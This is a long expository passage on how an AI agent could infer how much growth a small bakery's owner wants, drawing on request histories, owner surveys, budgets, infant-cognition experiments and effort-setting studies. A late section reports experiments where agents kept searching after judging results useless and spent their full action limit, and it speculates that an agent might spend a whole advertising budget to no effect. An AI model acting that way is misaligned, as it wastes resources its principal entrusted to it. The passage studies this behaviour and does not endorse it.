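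A much larger dataset provides evidence against daily earnings targets. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), Farber used records of every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when earnings were good, whether or not they had expected it, as standard economics predicts for people without daily targets. Five years of complete records should probably count for more than 584 shifts, but a citywide pattern can hide differences between drivers. Crawford and Meng mention a study by Kirk Doran that had enough data to analyze each driver individually. Some drivers in that study behaved as if they had targets and others didn't.

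Neither dataset records what drivers said their targets were, so neither can show directly that a driver's past average measures his target. A past average can predict behaviour for other reasons. For example, a driver who collects his children at four will stop at about the same time every day, even if he hasn't earned what he wanted.

Still, an agent can borrow two precautions from the method. It should leave the current job out when it estimates what the owner usually settles for, and it should base that estimate on jobs done in similar circumstances. For example, a bakery's December orders are a poor guide to what its owner wants in February.

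### Firms and last year's result

Management researchers allow the level to move. Richard Cyert and James March proposed in 1963 that a firm's aspiration level this year is a weighted average of last year's level, last year's result and the results of comparable firms. Leaving the other firms aside, Henrich Greve's later version of the rule is

new level = *a* × old level + (1 − *a*) × last result

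*A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations* (Bromiley and Harris, 2014) reports that Greve tried different values of *a* and kept 0.2, which best predicted what firms did. Suppose the bakery owner hoped for 36 online orders a week last year and got 40. Her new aspiration level would be 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 40, or 39.2. The latest result has a weight of 0.8, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.032, so anything older than two years hardly counts.

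But the owner already has 40 orders and has just asked for more. A weighted average of an old level and an old result can never be higher than both, so the formula can't produce 50 or 80. Bromiley and Harris similarly object that the full version can imply that a firm with a long record of beating its industry aspires to do worse than it did last year. One rival formula avoids this by setting an above-average firm's level at 1.05 times its last result, which would be 42 orders for the bakery.

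These figures make more sense as a floor, because the theory behind them describes when managers become dissatisfied enough to look for improvements. An owner whose orders fell to 35 might well start to worry, but that level differs from the amount that would satisfy her when she asks for growth. An agent that aimed for 39 or 42 would do almost nothing.

Bromiley and Harris also tested how well the formulas do their own job. They compared three ways of measuring a firm's level:

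- a weighted average of its own past and its industry's results;
- two separate levels, one for each comparison;
- a single level that switches, so that firms below the industry average look to the industry and firms above it look to their own past.

Bromiley and Harris tested how well each measure explained research spending, misreported accounts and the spread of analysts' profit forecasts. In 18 comparisons, the separate levels fit best in nine, the switching level in eight, and the weighted average, which is the formula closest to Cyert and March's original, in one. One year of history worked better than two, which they attributed to budgeting, because managers spend a whole year looking at last year's figures and rarely see older ones.

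The best weights were also unstable. In the weighted average, the weight on other firms was 0.1 for two of the outcomes and 0.6 for research spending. The samples differed somewhat, but we would hope for closer agreement if the formula had recovered a real target. Even so, each of the three measures generally gave statistically significant results when used alone. A stand-in for the target can be inaccurate and still predict behaviour fairly well, which is a reason for caution about the taxi averages too.

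Some records do show targets directly, such as the annual forecasts that company managers publish. *Setting the Bar* uses these forecasts to measure how far actual targets depart from the usual stand-ins. It argues that managers set higher public targets when they need to attract resources and lower ones when missing a target would harm them more. So even an explicit number needs some care. If the bakery owner wrote "120 orders a week" in a loan application, the number may be higher than her real target because she was partly trying to get the loan.

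### Satisfied or stuck

Suppose the agent ran a Christmas campaign for the bakery last December. Online orders rose from 40 to 50 a week, then fell back to 40 in January after the campaign ended. The simplest explanation is that 50 was enough for the owner, but the owner may also have run out of money for adverts, had no time to pack more boxes, or thought that nothing else was worth trying. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) add that a person may settle for an option because they don't know a better one exists.

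How strongly stopping at 50 orders suggests that an owner wanted 50 depends on how many owners who wanted more would also have stopped there. Suppose nine in ten owners who want 50 would stop at 50. If only one in ten owners who want 80 would also stop there, the stop multiplies the odds that the owner wants 50 rather than 80 by nine. If six in ten would, because small advertising budgets tend to run out around that point, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

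A campaign that never reached the level the owner wanted is even less informative about what that level was. If orders stopped at 47 and she kept asking for more, she wanted more than 47, but the level could have been 50 or 200. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. An agent that averaged the results of all her past campaigns would treat 47 as an amount she had settled for, and would tend to underestimate how much she wants.

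*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) shows that final choices can reveal little. The paper is mainly about people who choose from sets of options that the researcher can't see, but a short sketch without data applies its result to satisficers. Each person looks through the options in some order and takes the first that meets her threshold, or the last one she looked at if none does. The researcher sees only what people chose, and doesn't know their thresholds or the order in which they looked.

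In an invented example, a hundred bakery owners choose between marketing plans that would bring 50, 80 or 200 orders a week. Sixty choose the first plan, thirty the second and ten the third. This doesn't mean that sixty of them want 50 orders, because an owner who wants only 50 will take the 200 plan if she happens to see it first.

When nothing is known about the order, Epstein and Patel's condition is that the share of people who chose from any group of options must be at least as large as the share whose thresholds ruled out every option outside it. An owner who wants 200 can only choose the third plan, so at most ten owners want 200. Owners who want 80 or 200 can only choose the second or third plan, so at most forty owners want 80 or 200. The condition sets no minimum for either number, so all hundred owners might want just 50.

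The choices are even harder to interpret if some owners want 300, which no plan offers. These owners end up with whichever plan they saw last, which could be any of the three. The sixty who took the smallest plan might then all have wanted 50 and been satisfied, or all have wanted 300 and been disappointed, and the choices are equally consistent with both. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data rule out some distributions of thresholds but leave more than one possible.

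These choices are much more useful if we know the order in which owners saw the plans. If every owner saw them from smallest to largest, then sixty were content with 50, thirty passed over 50 and took 80, and ten turned down both and wanted 200 or more. The hundred choices then give almost the whole distribution of how much owners want. An agent can produce this kind of evidence by working upwards in steps and noting at which steps the owner tells it to continue.

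Records of the search can also help to separate satisfaction from giving up. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that someone who stops because she is satisfied should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at them all. Going back to an earlier option is a sign that she stopped for another reason. If the owner tried adverts, then a delivery platform, and then returned to adverts, she may have settled for the best of a disappointing set.

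### Reading a request history

Caplin and colleagues were strict about what counted as a stop. A student had to make no further selections, press the submit button, and be holding something other than the best option on the list. Otherwise, the student might have run out of time, or might have searched on and found nothing better. An agent reading old emails should be similarly strict. For the Christmas campaign, different records would support different conclusions about the owner's level at the time:

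| Record | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She says "that's enough" at 50, with money and measures left | 50 or less | The kitchen was full |
| She says "that's enough" as the budget runs out | Very little | She had spent enough |
| She pays for another week of adverts at 45 | More than 45 | She wanted to make up for a bad week |
| She reopens the task at 50, or asks for more unprompted | More than 50 | Her level had risen since |
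| She praises the result | At least her floor | Politeness |
| She doesn't reply | Almost nothing | She was busy |

The first and third records together would put her level between 45 and 50, which is about as precise as a history is likely to get. Requests to continue are generally better evidence than stops, because running out of money or time can make a person stop short but rarely makes her ask for more. But she has to give something up for what she requests, since an owner who lets free orders keep arriving hasn't shown that she would pay for them.

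Praise is easy to overrate, because an owner who wanted 50 orders and one who wanted 80 would both write "Brilliant, thank you!" at 50. What the owner did next is more useful evidence. If she praised the result but asked a week later whether the agent could find a few more, the agent should rely on that request rather than the praise.

An old level can also go out of date. The clearest sign is a new request that goes past it. If she was content with 40 orders last year, has 40 now and asks for more, then 40 is no longer enough. Another sign is a change in costs or capacity, such as a second oven or a cheaper way to deliver. The firm studies suggest that a result from two years ago deserves little weight even when nothing obvious has changed, though large companies with annual budgets may forget old results faster than a baker does.

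It may also be unclear whether the absolute or the proportional increase carries over. The owner said last year's rise from 32 orders to 40 was plenty. A similar rise from 40 could mean eight more orders, for a total of 48, or a quarter more, for a total of 50. The difference is trivial here but would matter if the shop had grown tenfold in between.

A language model may not use a history of past choices well. In the flight-recommendation test described earlier, a small model without special training matched the ideal assistant little more often than chance, even though it could see the two flights the user had rejected as well as the one she preferred. The bakery's inbox is more likely to contain a final order count and a thank-you, with no record of the rejected alternatives.

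The agent can at least keep better records of its own jobs. When the Christmas campaign ends, it could note the number of orders, the money left, the measures it hadn't tried, and who ended the campaign and in what words. One line is enough, such as "Owner stopped it at 50 a week, 120 euros unspent, oven full". Next year's agent would then know that 50 orders a week was the kitchen's limit last December, and that the owner might have wanted more if she could have baked them.

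## The size of a business: evidence from surveys of owners

An agent that has never worked for the bakery has no past requests to read, but it can see that the business is small, with one shop and 40 online orders a week. It might guess that the owner wants only modest growth. Researchers have surveyed thousands of owners about growth, though they have asked whether owners want it more often than how much they want.

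### What new owners want

*What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey of Americans who were starting businesses. Interviewers screened 31,845 people in 2005 and found 1,214 who were setting up a business but not yet running it. By the first detailed interviews in 2006, 602 of them had some revenue. In 2010, 162 had revenue from the same venture.

The new owners had to choose between two statements: "I want this new business to be as large as possible" and "I want a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees." The first was chosen by 24 per cent of all the owners, 23 per cent of those who already had revenue and 28 per cent of those who had revenue in 2010. The median owner expected the business to have four employees after five years.

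The choice was crude, because neither statement suits someone who wants to reach 15 employees and then stop. Many of the owners who chose "as large as possible" also seem to have had a modest size in mind. About nine in ten of the new owners expected 29 employees or fewer, so more than half of those who chose that statement must have expected the same. They may have hoped for more than they expected, but an agent shouldn't take "as big as we can get" from a small firm as a request for unlimited growth.

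Interviewers also asked people why they were starting a business and accepted up to two reasons. Half gave at least one non-financial reason, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, and 34 per cent mentioned income. These reasons only slightly predicted how large people wanted the business to be. Hurst and Pugsley estimate that about 32 per cent of those who mentioned a business idea or new product but no non-financial reason wanted the largest possible business. The figure was about 24 per cent among those who gave a non-financial reason but mentioned no business idea or new product.

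All these answers concern staff, but the bakery owner asked for orders. She could perhaps go from 40 orders to 80 without hiring anyone, so she could want to keep her staff small and still want to double her online trade. The same problem affects the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey that covered 53 economies in 2025. According to the Enterprise Research Centre, its UK researchers measure growth ambition by the number of jobs that early-stage entrepreneurs expect to create, so a baker who wanted 80 orders and planned to pack them herself would count as having no growth ambition.

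### Growth aims by size of firm

The UK government's *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024* (2025) covers sales as well as staff. Between October 2024 and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 8,396 firms with 1 to 249 employees.

| | 1–9 employees | 10–49 employees | 50–249 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim to grow sales over the next three years | 67% | 85% | 89% |
| Expect higher sales in 12 months' time | 29% | 40% | 52% |
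| Expect more employees in 12 months' time | 16% | 33% | 43% |

Larger firms are more likely to want growth, but two thirds of the smallest want it too. Among firms of all sizes in accommodation and food, which includes restaurants and pubs, 77 per cent wanted growth.

The wording of the question affects owners' answers at least as much as the size of the firm does. More than twice as many of the smallest firms aim for higher sales as expect them within a year. In Ipsos' *SME Finance Monitor Q4 2025 Report* (2026), only 41 per cent of small and medium-sized UK firms were *planning* to grow, down six points on 2024. In the United States, a quarterly survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that 73 per cent of small businesses expected higher revenue in the next year, with little difference between firms of different sizes. In a later Chamber survey, though, firms with fewer than five employees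 were less likely than larger ones to expect to take on staff. A firm's size therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it expects to hire than to whether it expects higher sales.

The bakery owner has already asked for more online orders, so she is one of the owners who want some growth. The agent needs to know how much she wants.

### From a survey to a prior

The best figures on how much growth firms want come from a companion report, *Small Business Survey 2024* (2025), on 1,484 UK firms that took part every year from 2021 to 2024. Interviewers asked the firms that aimed to grow how much they wanted sales to rise over three years. About half wanted a rise of 10 to 24 per cent, and only 7 per cent wanted to at least double their sales.

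The table below converts the 2024 answers into weekly online orders for the bakery in two ways. The third column assumes that online orders grow at the same rate as the bakery's total sales. The fourth assumes that online orders make up a fifth of sales and account for all the growth. The published table gives identical figures for 50–74 and 75–99 per cent in every year, apparently because of a duplicated row, so the table below combines the two bands.

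| Rise in sales wanted over three years | Share of firms that aim to grow | Orders, if online grows in step | Orders, if online supplies all the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9% | 21.0% | 41–43 | 42–58 |
| 10–24% | 49.4% | 44–49 | 60–88 |
| 25–49% | 16.0% | 50–59 | 90–138 |
| 50–99% | 6.5% | 60–79 | 140–238 |
| 100% or more | 6.9% | 80 or more | 240 or more |

The agent can get a prior for 50, 80 and 200 orders by assigning each band to the level closest to most of it. The top band in the third column has no upper limit, so suppose one in seven of those firms wants something nearer to 200 than to 80.

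| | 50 orders | 80 orders | 200 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented prior used earlier | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Survey prior, online grows in step | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Survey prior, online supplies all the growth | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Venture-funded firm of the same size (invented) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The two survey priors come from the same answers and differ only in how online orders relate to the rest of the business. Given the two clues from the earlier calculation, the 300-euro budget and the remark that last year's growth was plenty, the posterior for 50 orders is 0.95 under the first survey prior and 0.44 under the second. If a missing order is as bad as an unwanted one, the agent should aim for 50 in the first case and 80 in the second. It can often find out which case is closer by looking at the accounts, and that is probably more useful than knowing how many people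 work in the shop.

The last row is for a firm that also has one kitchen and 40 orders a week, but has taken money from venture capitalists, who usually profit only if the firm becomes much more valuable. Hurst and Pugsley cite research showing that firms that seek such funding are much more likely to grow than other small businesses. They don't report how much growth the founders want, so the numbers here are a guess. If the agent used only this prior, and the two kinds of error were equally bad, it would aim for 200.

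An agent should be somewhat cautious with the survey priors even for an ordinary bakery. The report gives the amounts only for small and medium-sized firms as a whole. The interviewers asked about three years, whereas the bakery owner may be thinking of this summer. They also asked about sales in money. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, sales can grow by 9 per cent in three years with no increase in orders. The firms were also mostly old. By 2024, 65 per cent had been trading for more than 20 years, and Ipsos found that firms aged two to five years were nearly twice as likely to have grown as those over 15.

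### Whether stated aims mean much

Owners might tell an interviewer that they want growth and then do little about it. The UK panel allows a partial check because the same firms reported their expectations one year and their results the next.

| Year of result | Sales rose, among firms that had expected it | Sales rose, among all firms in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68% | 60% |
| 2023 | 60% | 43% |
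| 2024 | 52% | 41% |

Firms that expected sales growth achieved it only 9 to 17 percentage points more often than the panel as a whole. That comparison somewhat understates the difference, since the panel includes the firms that expected growth. For staff numbers the gap was 20 to 23 points, perhaps because firms have more control over hiring than over sales. New American owners were poor forecasters too. Among those whose businesses had revenue in 2006, the median owner expected to have three employees after five years, but Hurst and Pugsley report that nearly all the surviving firms had at most one after four years.

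However, this is weak evidence that owners are wrong about what they want. If the bakery owner hoped for 80 orders and got 55, she misjudged the market rather than her own wishes. It would be stronger evidence if owners who say they want growth turned down chances to pay for it, but neither survey tested that.

The wish for growth is also fairly stable. Of the 1,199 panel firms that aimed to grow in 2021, 87 per cent still did in 2023. The lack of a growth aim was less stable, since about half of the firms without one in 2023 had one a year later. An agent should therefore rely less on an old note saying that the owner "isn't looking to grow" than on an old note saying that she is.

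### What size leaves out

A business can be small because its owner likes it that way or because it can't easily get bigger. Hurst and Pugsley describe both possibilities. Some owners value control and flexible hours, which may be harder to keep as a firm grows. Others work in trades such as plumbing or dentistry, where a small firm may be the most efficient kind. Costs can also limit growth. In the *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024*, 57 per cent of firms with plans for growth-related activities said rising costs had affected those plans, as did 65 per cent of such firms in accommodation and food.

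An outsider who sees only a small bakery can't tell whether the owner wants it small or lacks the means to expand. If her oven can bake for only 120 online orders a week, the agent learns something about how many orders she can fill, but much less about how many she wants. She may have wanted 200 for years and never had the money for a second oven. If the agent finds a kitchen she could rent cheaply at night, her oven no longer limits her to 120 orders, and it would be a mistake to keep the target low because of it.

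The person typing the request may not be the owner. The UK interviewers spoke only to owners, managing directors and other senior directors, so their figures don't cover what an employee would ask for. Suppose the bakery's part-time marketing assistant gets a bonus at 60 online orders a week. She would probably count the goal as met at 60, but the agent works for the bakery, and the owner may have chosen 60 only as a first step. This is more likely to matter in bigger firms, where owners seldom give such instructions themselves. Before using a prior built from owners' answers, the agent should check who is asking and whether someone else set the target.

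### The objection to group averages

Suppose the bakery owner does want 200 orders. Under the first survey prior, 50 orders starts out 87 times as probable as 200, purely because of what other owners want. If each of her remarks is five times as likely from someone who wants 200 as from someone who wants 50, she needs three of them before 200 becomes more probable than 50. She could need more if the remarks aren't independent. The founder of the venture-funded firm needs no such remarks. That seems unfair to the bakery owner, who has to give more evidence to be believed.

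Such errors also consistently affect the same people. An agent that served thousands of small firms could be right about most of their owners but wrong about nearly all the ambitious ones. The objection would be stronger if the agent used the owner's sex or ethnicity, which the UK interviewers also asked about, because size at least describes the business.

The agent can't avoid assuming something about bakers. Even giving 50, 80 and 200 a third each is an assumption, and it fits the first set of survey figures badly. But the agent can give the survey prior less weight. If it averages the first survey prior with an even split, the three levels start at about 0.60, 0.23 and 0.17. One remark of the same strength then makes 200 more likely than 50, and a plain statement such as "I want to open a second shop next year" should settle the question. Accuracy is a reason to do this as well as fairness,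 because the survey figures describe total sales over three years at firms of many sizes, not online orders at one bakery.

The looser prior can make the agent aim too high for owners who want only a little growth. If a missing order is four times as bad as an unwanted one, an agent with no other evidence would aim for 50 orders under the original survey prior and 80 under the looser one. An owner who wanted 50 can limit the excess if the agent reports to her when it reaches that number, but an owner who wanted 200 has no such protection if the agent stops at 50 and treats the job as finished.

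## The resources offered: evidence from experiments with people and AI agents

The bakery owner has set aside 300 euros for the job. What people will give up for something is evidence of how much it is worth to them, so the agent should be able to infer something about her wishes from the sum. But she might pay 300 euros because she wants a lot of orders or because she badly wants a few, so the agent can't infer how many she wants from the sum alone.

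### From cost to value

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that people interpret each other's actions in terms of costs and rewards from infancy. On their account, we expect others to choose whatever gives them the highest utility *U*, which is the reward *R* of reaching a goal minus the cost *C* of getting there:

*U* = *R* − *C*

In this theory, nobody pursues a goal that costs more than it is worth to them. If someone accepts a cost, the goal is therefore worth at least that much to them, and if they refuse a higher cost, it is worth at most that higher amount. Suppose the agent knows only that the extra orders are worth between 0 and 1,000 euros to the owner. If she agrees to spend 300 euros on them, they are worth at least 300. If she then refuses to spend 500, they are worth between 300 and 500.

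The agent can learn much more from some answers than from others. The owner would agree to spend 20 euros whether the orders were worth 30 euros to her or 1,000, so the agent would learn very little from her agreement. If she agreed to spend 900, the agent would know that she values them highly. If she refused to spend even 20 euros, the agent would know that she hardly cares about them. But if she refused to spend 900, the orders could still be worth anything up to that amount to her.

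These limits are approximate because people misjudge their own costs and rewards. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for this with the same kind of formula as Jeon and colleagues, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one. If the owner's judgement is moderately noisy (a noise setting of 50 euros in the formula), she would accept a 300-euro bill 88 per cent of the time when the orders were worth 400 euros to her, and 27 per cent of the time when they were worth only 250.

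The calculus is "naive" because it describes what ordinary people assume about each other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that real people depart from it in many economic settings, and buying adverts may well be one of them. So evidence that people reason this way gives no reason to think the reasoning is right about bakers.

It does keep an agent from overlooking how hard or expensive each option was to get, though. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The puppet chose each snack equally often, but the children concluded that it preferred crackers. An agent reading old records should likewise account for price. If the owner once bought ten extra orders for 100 euros when she could have had forty for 400, she may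 still have wanted forty. The purchase suggests only that the other thirty weren't worth another 300 euros to her.

### What infants infer from effort

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments that tested a simple form of this inference on 80 infants. The infants watched films in which an animated character tried to reach one of two other characters. In the first experiment, a barrier fell in its path each time. To reach one target, the character jumped over a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped over a medium barrier but turned back from a tall one, so it reached both targets equally often.

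In the test films, the barriers were gone and the character stood midway between the two targets. It approached one target in some films and the other in the rest. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and they looked longer when the character chose the target it had put less effort into reaching.

A higher barrier also means a longer path and a faster jump, so the infants might have been responding to path length or speed. The second experiment used ramps of different steepness and the third used gaps of different widths, and both gave the same result. This suggests that the infants were responding to something like effort.

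In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), Liu, Pepe and colleagues extended the work from effort to danger. The character made identical jumps over trenches of different depths to reach the targets and never fell, so the targets differed only in how far it could have fallen. Thirteen-month-olds again looked longer when the character chose the target it had risked less to reach. Ten-month-olds showed no clear preference.

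| Cost shown in the films | Infants | Looking time when the character chose the target it had paid less for | Looking time when it chose the target it had paid more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher barriers | 24, aged 10 months | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Steeper ramps | 24, aged 10 months | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Wider gaps | 32, aged 10 months | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Deeper trenches | 32, aged 13 months | 24.6 seconds | 21.5 seconds |
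| Deeper trenches | 32, aged 10 months | 19.5 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

The last two rows are weak evidence that infants begin to infer value from danger around their first birthday, because the two age groups in the trench experiments didn't differ significantly from each other. The 2022 paper successfully extends the earlier finding that infants infer value from effort, but this is somewhat less reassuring than a repeat of the original experiment by another laboratory. The two papers' teams overlap, and the replication in the 2022 paper is of a separate finding that infants expect others to avoid danger.

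The result on danger suggests that an agent should also count the risks a person accepts as resources. If the owner lets the agent sign a year's contract with a delivery platform, she accepts a risk, which is evidence of how much she wants the orders even if she pays nothing today. The agent should also count her own time and her permission for it to write to her customers.

The films also suggest that an effort or expense is most informative when someone would accept it for a goal they want more but refuse it for one they want less. The character jumped the medium barrier for one target and refused to for the other, and that difference alone was enough to tell which it preferred. If it had only jumped low barriers, the infants would have had no reason to think it preferred either target. The bakery's agent should similarly look for an expense that an owner who wants 80 orders would accept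 and an owner who wants 50 would refuse.

But the infants only had to work out which of two goals the character valued more. None of these experiments examined how much of a goal would satisfy the character.

### What 300 euros buys

The agent needs prices to convert what a goal is worth to someone into how much of it they want. If each added weekly order costs 10 euros in advertising, 300 euros buys 30 more and takes the bakery from 40 to 70 orders a week.

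| | 50 orders | 80 orders | 200 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weekly orders needed | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Cost if adverts supply them all | 100 euros | 400 euros | 1,600 euros |
| Cost if a better order page supplies ten for nothing | 0 euros | 300 euros | 1,500 euros |

An offer of 300 euros fits a wish for 50 or 80 orders far better than a wish for 200, because it is only about a fifth of what an owner would need to get 200. This is why the earlier calculation gave 200 a low likelihood. Whether the offer fits 50 better than 80 depends on how many orders the agent can bring in without spending money. An owner who expected the order page to bring in ten orders would need exactly 300 euros to reach 80, though few owners will have worked this out.

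If the agent aims at 50 orders, it will need to spend at most 100 euros. The owner's offer of 300 euros shows that she would accept paying that much if the job required it. But she would rather get the same result for less, because a cost always counts against a goal in the naive utility calculus.

Her offer also doesn't show that every euro of it is worth spending. Suppose the first ten extra orders are worth 30 euros each to her and the next twenty are worth 2 euros each. All thirty are worth 340 euros, so she would agree to pay 300 for them and come out 40 ahead. But if the agent stops after ten, she gets 300 euros of value for 100 and comes out 200 ahead, which is 160 euros better than if the agent had used up the budget.

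The budget is therefore a ceiling on spending but not on orders, so free orders past 70 are still welcome.

### When the sum misleads

The upper limit is less certain than the lower one. In the infant films, the character looked at the taller barrier and turned back, whereas an owner who types "300 euros" may never have considered 400, so her budget doesn't show that she would refuse to pay it. The agent could find out whether she would pay 400 by telling her what 300 euros is likely to buy and what another 100 would add.

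Here too, the owner may not know what adverts cost, so the agent should divide her budget by the price she believes. If she thinks each extra weekly order costs 2 euros, 300 euros would take her to 190 orders a week. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that people act on the costs and rewards they expect, so an observer should rely less on the choices of someone inexperienced. In one of their experiments, four-year-olds saw two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit, and one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly picked that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruit before. A budget that the owner names after seeing some quotes is therefore better evidence than one she names before.

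People also misstate budgets on purpose, and whether they overstate or understate them depends on whom they are dealing with. An employee who needs a manager's approval may ask for 450 euros hoping to get 300, which accountants call *budgetary slack*, or padding. An owner hiring a supplier may say she has 300 euros when she would pay 600, because she expects the supplier to charge whatever she admits to having. An agent that believed both of them would expect the employee to want about 85 orders and the owner about 70, when their real budgets suggest 70 and 100.

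Money an owner has already spent is better evidence than a stated budget, because an old advertising invoice, for example, shows a cost the owner accepted. The infant experiments don't show how much people overstate their budgets, since the characters in them act and never state a budget. They therefore give an agent no standard correction to apply, and cutting every stated budget by a third would make the error worse for owners who understate theirs.

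Some users don't choose their budget. A chain may give each of its shops 300 euros a month for marketing, or the agent's own software may preset a 300-euro limit that many users never change. If everyone has the same budget regardless of how much they want, the agent should keep its prior. If some users chose their budget and others didn't, it should update a little. Suppose half of owners leave the preset 300 euros alone and the other half choose a sum with the likelihoods used earlier. The probability of 200 orders then falls from 0.15 to about 0.12, compared with 0.04 if every owner had chosen the sum deliberately.

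How much an agent can infer from the sum also depends on how rich the principal is. The same sum can be a greater sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one, just as the same task can be harder for a weak person than for a strong one. Even toddlers seem to take such differences into account. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024), Woo, Liu and colleagues showed 16-month-olds two characters pushing boulders of the same size up hills, after one had proved stronger. The toddlers preferred a helper who assisted the weaker one. This evidence is indirect because it concerns whom toddlers like, not how much they think a goal is worth. Woo and colleagues also note that some related findings about infants' liking for helpers have failed to replicate.

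A large hotel group can easily spend more than 300 euros, so its agreement to spend that much shows little about how much it values the result, but a firm refusal to go higher would show a lot. For the bakery's owner, spending 300 euros may be a real sacrifice, so her offer is strong evidence that she cares. Her refusal to go higher may only mean that she has no more money.

A person may also spend effort or money for reasons unrelated to the goal. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds two characters on their way to some food, with blocks in their path. When each character had to push its own block, the infants looked longer if the characters took the harder route, as the calculus predicts. When the harder route had one big block that the characters could push together, the infants looked longer if the characters took the easier route. The infants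 seem to have expected the characters to work together even when it took more effort. Similarly, if the bakery owner buys a 300-euro advert in the parish magazine, she may be supporting the parish more than seeking orders. An agent that attributed the whole sum to the orders would then overestimate how much she wanted them.

### How AI agents respond to a stated budget

An agent might understand all this about budgets and still spend the whole sum. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop using a tool that has stopped helping them. Seven agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, usually with a limit of eight actions. In some runs, the experimenters made the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions. They asked each agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful or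 useless.

The agents called a failing source's results useless in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, but most of them kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, stopped on 1 question out of 292.

Zhang and colleagues then told some of the models about the limit, showed them a running count and said that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three smallest models now answered more often, but they in effect used the limit as a deadline. On a failing source, between 51 and 79 per cent of their answers came on the last allowed action. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they moved their answers to the sixteenth, making roughly twice as many searches but getting no more questions right.

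Searches were free in that version and stating the limit improved the models' scores, so waiting for the deadline was not foolish in itself. But charging for each search didn't stop the smallest models from waiting. Writing a stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly, even for the models that followed it best. Building the rule into the software around the model worked reliably. After five useless results in a row, the software left the model no option but to answer. Success on failing sources then rose for every model, and doubling the limit no longer delayed the usual stopping point.

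Stronger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-32B, a larger model told about the limit, answered around the sixth action, and doubling the limit delayed its answer by only one step. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used all its actions on 45 per cent of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either of their two Claude models with a stated limit alone, so the finding about deadlines comes mainly from small open models, which are far behind the best current ones.

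The limit in this test was also a rule of the exercise. Nobody offered it because they wanted something, and each question had one right answer, so there was no amount for the agent to infer. The results therefore can't show whether a model would treat a large budget as a sign that its principal wants more. They do suggest that the bakery's agent, given 300 euros and no separate target, might notice that its adverts had stopped bringing in customers and still keep buying them until the money ran out. If the owner then raised the limit to 600 euros as a precaution, the agent might spend that too. A check outside the model would be safer, such as a payment system that blocks further adverts at 50 orders until the owner agrees to continue.

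### How hard an agent should think

Many language models also have an *effort setting*, which controls how much computation the model uses on a task. The user chooses a level such as low, medium or high, and usually pays more for higher levels. A high setting doesn't necessarily mean that the user wants a lot.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort settings on four benchmarks, two of exam-style questions and two of longer computing tasks. Higher effort usually raised the total number of tasks solved, but models often failed tasks they had solved with less effort. For example, when GPT-5.6-sol moved from its second-highest tested setting to its highest on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at the lower setting, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

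This is weaker evidence against high effort than it may appear, because the models tried each of the longer tasks only once per setting, and a model can fail on a second attempt by bad luck. When Sun and colleagues checked this with four runs per task on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as they would by chance. They don't claim that extra effort makes a model worse at any particular task.

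Their evidence on cost is stronger. Among tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For such software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on computation than a budget that the model draws on as needed. An agent should draw on the bakery owner's budget only as needed, so that an easy job leaves most of the money unspent.

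More effort also changed the agents' methods. In one version of the repair tasks, the correct fix was hidden in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at its highest tested setting. Giving an agent more money may not have a similar effect, but a principal who offers extra resources may change how the agent works as well as how much work it does.

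None of these tests asked a model to infer what a user wanted, and the effort setting would be a poor clue anyway. What people spend shows how much they value something only if they know roughly what they are paying for. Sun and colleagues point out that users choose the setting before they know whether it will help, and can't tell afterwards whether a cheaper one would have done. The settings' names can also mislead users about cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, turning its reasoning off cost more than four times as much as the low setting, because the model took many more steps. And someone who asks for a good plan to win ten orders may choose high effort because they want the plan to be good, not because they want more than ten orders.

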